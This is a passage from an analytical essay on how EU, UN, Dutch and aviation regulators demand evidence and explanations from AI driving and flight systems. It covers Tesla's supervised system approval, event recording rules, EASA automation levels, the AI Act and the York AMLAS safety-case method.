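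The regulation's numbers support Eriksson's view that approval leaves the main question open. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to show that it met the indicative limit of one death in ten million hours. The EU has capped most types of driverless vehicle at 1,500 registrations a year. If a manufacturer added 1,500 vehicles at the start of each year and ran each one for 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would reach 30 million hours early in its fourth year. Until then, the fleet's record alone could not show that the authority had been right to approve the vehicles.

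A defender of the scheme would reply, as Kalra and Paddock argue, that test-driving alone cannot provide this evidence before the vehicles go on sale. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with rare side effects, so they approve drugs after limited trials and continue to monitor them. Learner drivers also practise among pedestrians who never agreed to it. And if driverless vehicles prevent injuries, delaying them until every doubt is gone would also harm people.

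The defender could add that the EU has kept the experiment small by capping the number of vehicles. At the indicative limit, the first 1,500 vehicles would cause about 0.45 deaths in a year. The European Commission has begun to lift the cap, but only for self-parking cars.

This is a convincing defence of learning from vehicles in use, but it does not answer every objection to how the EU does it. Participants in a drug trial have agreed to take part, whereas a cyclist beside a driverless shuttle has not. Doctors elsewhere can usually read a trial's results, but the shuttle's reports go to the authorities and the Commission, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them. Publishing them would not give the cyclist a choice, but it would let independent researchers check whether the experiment was going well.

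### What a driverless vehicle has to record

The 2022 regulation comes closest to requiring an explanation of a single decision in its rules on data recording. The vehicle must record certain events, including the start and end of emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, system failures and abandoned lane changes. For each event it stores the time, the position, the software version and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate".

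The regulation does not define what counts as a reason. If a car brakes for a plastic bag, recording "risk of collision" might be enough, although this would not show whether the detector mistook the bag for a child. The regulation also does not require evidence that the recorded reason is what actually caused the car to act. With an end-to-end model, a separate program might have to supply the reason, and it could record a plausible one that had nothing to do with the braking.

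These records would have been a poor substitute for Uber's logs after the crash in Tempe. Those logs showed the software repeatedly changing its label for the woman, whereas the required events include the emergency manoeuvre and the collision but not changes of label. An investigator with only the required data could learn when the car reacted, to within a second, but not why it reacted so late.

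Cars also carry an event data recorder, which saves crash data such as speed for a short period around an impact. In a driverless vehicle, investigators must be able to retrieve this data together with the system's recorded events from the last 30 seconds. The combined data can show when emergency braking began and whether the software or a person was driving, which matters a great deal in court. It doesn't answer most questions about perception.

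Much of this system comes from the United Nations, where countries agree on common technical rules for vehicles. The European Commission took the crash data from UN Regulation 160 and some of its lane-change and motorway tests from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Under the UN's new global rules, driverless vehicles are also judged by how they drive.

### Tesla's supervised system

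The most disputed European approval of 2026 was for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at once, and remains legally responsible. The regulation on driverless vehicles therefore does not apply to it.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD on 10 April (Traficom, 2026) after more than 18 months of testing. The legal basis included UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance (Electrek, 2026) and an EU provision that lets a member state approve technology for which no common rules exist yet (heise, *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*). An approval under this provision is valid only in that country until other states recognise it or the EU extends it.

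RDW's published reasons are about performance and supervision. Sensors check whether the driver is looking at the road and has hands free to take the wheel. The system warns an inattentive driver and, if the warnings don't help, eventually becomes unavailable for a time. RDW first argued that this strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". Its later *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* calls the system "at least as safe".

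According to the later statement, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven by test vehicles in Europe with data from recent Teslas without the system. RDW's own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. None of the published reasons depends on anyone explaining why the software chose a particular manoeuvre.

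A distance of 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) is short for a statistical comparison. Human drivers in the American cities where Waymo operates have about 1.6 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles. At that rate, they would average fewer than two such crashes over this distance and have a one in six chance of having none. Even a record with no such crashes would therefore be weak evidence about the risk of serious crashes. RDW's direct tests matter more, because they included situations chosen to be difficult.

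By June, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Human drivers would have had about 24 airbag crashes over that distance at the American rate, although Dutch roads may well be safer. The statement does not define "relevant". The record is impressive if RDW counts every such crash, but it shows much less if RDW counts only those it blames on the software. Either way, the software and its human supervisors achieved the result together.

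In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, asked RDW to publish evidence that the system adds to the safety that compulsory features such as automatic emergency braking already provide. ETSC cited American research that had found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes. If that research is right, the system could be at least as safe as other assistance systems without making the "positive contribution to road safety" that RDW claims.

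ETSC also asked how quickly drivers react when their hands are off the wheel, whether the monitoring detects a phone in the driver's hand, and how RDW assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. These questions matter because RDW's case depends on the driver paying attention. A car that drives well for weeks could make its driver careless, just as Dell'Acqua's recruiters became careless when they had a better adviser. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman has asked the American regulator whether Tesla's monitoring works. RDW responds to comparisons with the US by saying that the American and European versions differ.

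Regulators can set a speed cap that anyone can understand without knowing why the software speeds. In April, the Swedish Transport Administration argued that the EU should not approve Tesla's FSD while it could exceed speed limits (Claims Journal, 2026). The dispute led to a tighter cap in November, when RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the permitted excess from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a road with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s², the car then needs about 19 metres to stop instead of 36, excluding reaction time.

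Most of the evidence is still not public. RDW says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information and the law limits what it can disclose. But it has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* objects that reports of failures and near-collisions stay confidential, so independent researchers cannot check how the systems perform.

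Because of this secrecy, much depends on the authority's independence. Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). The pressure does not prove that RDW gave way. But without the data, other people have to trust RDW's judgment, much as RDW has to trust a network it cannot fully explain.

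The other member states now have to decide. Approval across the EU needs the support of 55% of all member states (15 of 27), representing 65% of the population. *Tesla (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026) reports that twelve supported it by late November. The vote may take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### Explanations for engineers and for flight crews

Aviation authorities treat explanation as a separate subject. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limits, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. By this definition, whether a system is explainable depends on who will use the explanation and when.

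EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes explanations by who needs them and when. Developers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need them before approval or after an incident, when there is time to study them. Crews need them during operation, in a form they can use immediately.

Suppose a trained network finds the runway in camera images and helps a pilot land. Its developers would want to know whether it responds to the runway's edges or to the grass beside them, since a network that relies on grass might fail at an airport surrounded by sand. Investigators would want recorded images and outputs to rerun the approach. The pilot, with 30 seconds to landing, mainly needs to know whether to trust the position on the display. A warning that the camera view is poor would help, but a heat map highlighting the grass would be a distraction.

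EASA also adjusts its guidance to how much the machine does:

| Level | What the AI does | Where the human is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | Performs the task with its help |
| 2 | Cooperates or collaborates with a person | Shares the task with it |
| 3 | Performs advanced automation | Works remotely, or is absent |

EASA's earlier guidance covered only the first two levels. The newest version, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, covers all three. It also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts.

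Going from Level 1 to Level 3 changes who can use an explanation. At Level 2, a pilot who shares decisions with a machine needs to know enough to notice when its plan conflicts with the crew's. At Level 3, there may be no crew, and then an explanation during the flight is useful only if a remote operator has time to read it. More then depends on what engineers can establish before the flight and what investigators can recover after it.

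EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It asks that the person have a workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. This sets a higher standard of supervision than a legal statement that the pilot or driver remains responsible.

Most of these requirements are not yet general law. EASA has applied its earlier guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules do not cover. EASA published a formal proposal in November 2025, but it covers only Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would fit the general requirements into the rules for each area of aviation.

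### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a general demand for explanation. It requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The systems must also keep logs. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, disregard its output, stop it, and watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much.

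For some decisions, the Act also gives the affected person a right to an explanation. If a bank refuses someone a loan based on a high-risk system's score, for example, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act does not require the bank to trace the score through every weight of the model. This right fits Robbins's view that the need for an explanation depends on the decision.

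The van driver has no right to an explanation under the Act when a driverless car brakes for a bag. The right covers decisions that organisations make using systems the Act lists for particular uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment. AI in a car's brakes is not on that list. The list does include safety components used to manage road traffic, but the Act excludes them from this right.

Most of the Act's other requirements do not apply directly to vehicles and aircraft either, because EU law already regulates their safety separately. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for these products. EASA's proposal of November 2025 responds to this obligation and is meant to turn the Act's general requirements into detailed specifications for aviation.

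The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that it covers directly. For car and aircraft manufacturers, the dates when vehicle and aviation rules adopt the requirements matter more. The Act's transparency article does not apply directly to a car's driving network, so the manufacturer cannot cite it as proof that the network is explainable.

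### Safety cases for trained components

The University of York's guidance, AMLAS, gives engineers a complete method for arguing that a trained component is safe, which neither the vehicle regulation nor the AI Act provides. AMLAS has no legal force, but a manufacturer could use it to prepare the argument that an authority will examine.

The method follows the component through its development. Engineers first establish what the system needs from the component and turn those needs into requirements for the model, such as a limit on the size of the box it draws around a pedestrian. They then have to justify the training data, how they trained the model and the tests they used to verify it. Finally, they show that the model still works once installed in the machine. At each step they record why the evidence supports the claim and what could undermine it.

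Suppose a pedestrian detector's training data included few people carrying large objects. Under this method, the engineers should notice the gap when they compare the data with the conditions in which the car will operate. They can then collect more images, change the operating conditions or rely on a lidar-triggered brake that works without recognising people. They can do this without explaining the network, but only if somebody thinks of people who carry large objects.

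Interpretability can help where lists like this fall short. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, another part of the York guidance, treats it as a means of assurance whose purpose varies between projects. A company legally required to explain accidents needs explanations of individual decisions, while one for which no accident is acceptable may care more about a transparent model whose future behaviour engineers can predict. Ward also says interpretability should influence the choice of model. Otherwise, a company may discover only after a crash that nobody can explain the model it uses.

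The table compares what each set of rules or guidance asks for.

| Regime | Evidence demanded | Explanation demanded | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on driverless vehicles | Operating limits, scenario tests, audits and reports from use | The design, how inputs affect behaviour, and a brief reason for recorded events | The approval authority; investigators can use the records |
| UN rules for driverless vehicles | A safety case that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human | The argument for safety | The authority |
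| Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system | Track and road tests, driving data, driver monitoring and monthly reports | None for individual manoeuvres in the published reasons | RDW receives the evidence |
| EASA's guidance and proposals | Evidence about the data, the training and the human's role | Depends on the context and the level of automation | Developers, authorities, investigators and any crew |
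| AI Act, where it applies directly | Risk management, technical documents, logs and human oversight | Enough to interpret outputs; for some uses, the main elements of a decision | The organisation using the system; sometimes the person affected |
| York guidance (voluntary) | An argument from requirements and data to the installed model | Whatever the safety purpose calls for | Developers, users and investigators |

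None of these rules for vehicles guarantees an injured person an explanation. As a partial remedy, ETSC proposed in a letter to EU transport ministers that authorities treat crashes involving automated and assisted driving more like aviation incidents. Independent investigators would examine the crashes and publish their findings, as the NTSB did after Tempe, because a software fault in one car may exist in thousands of others.
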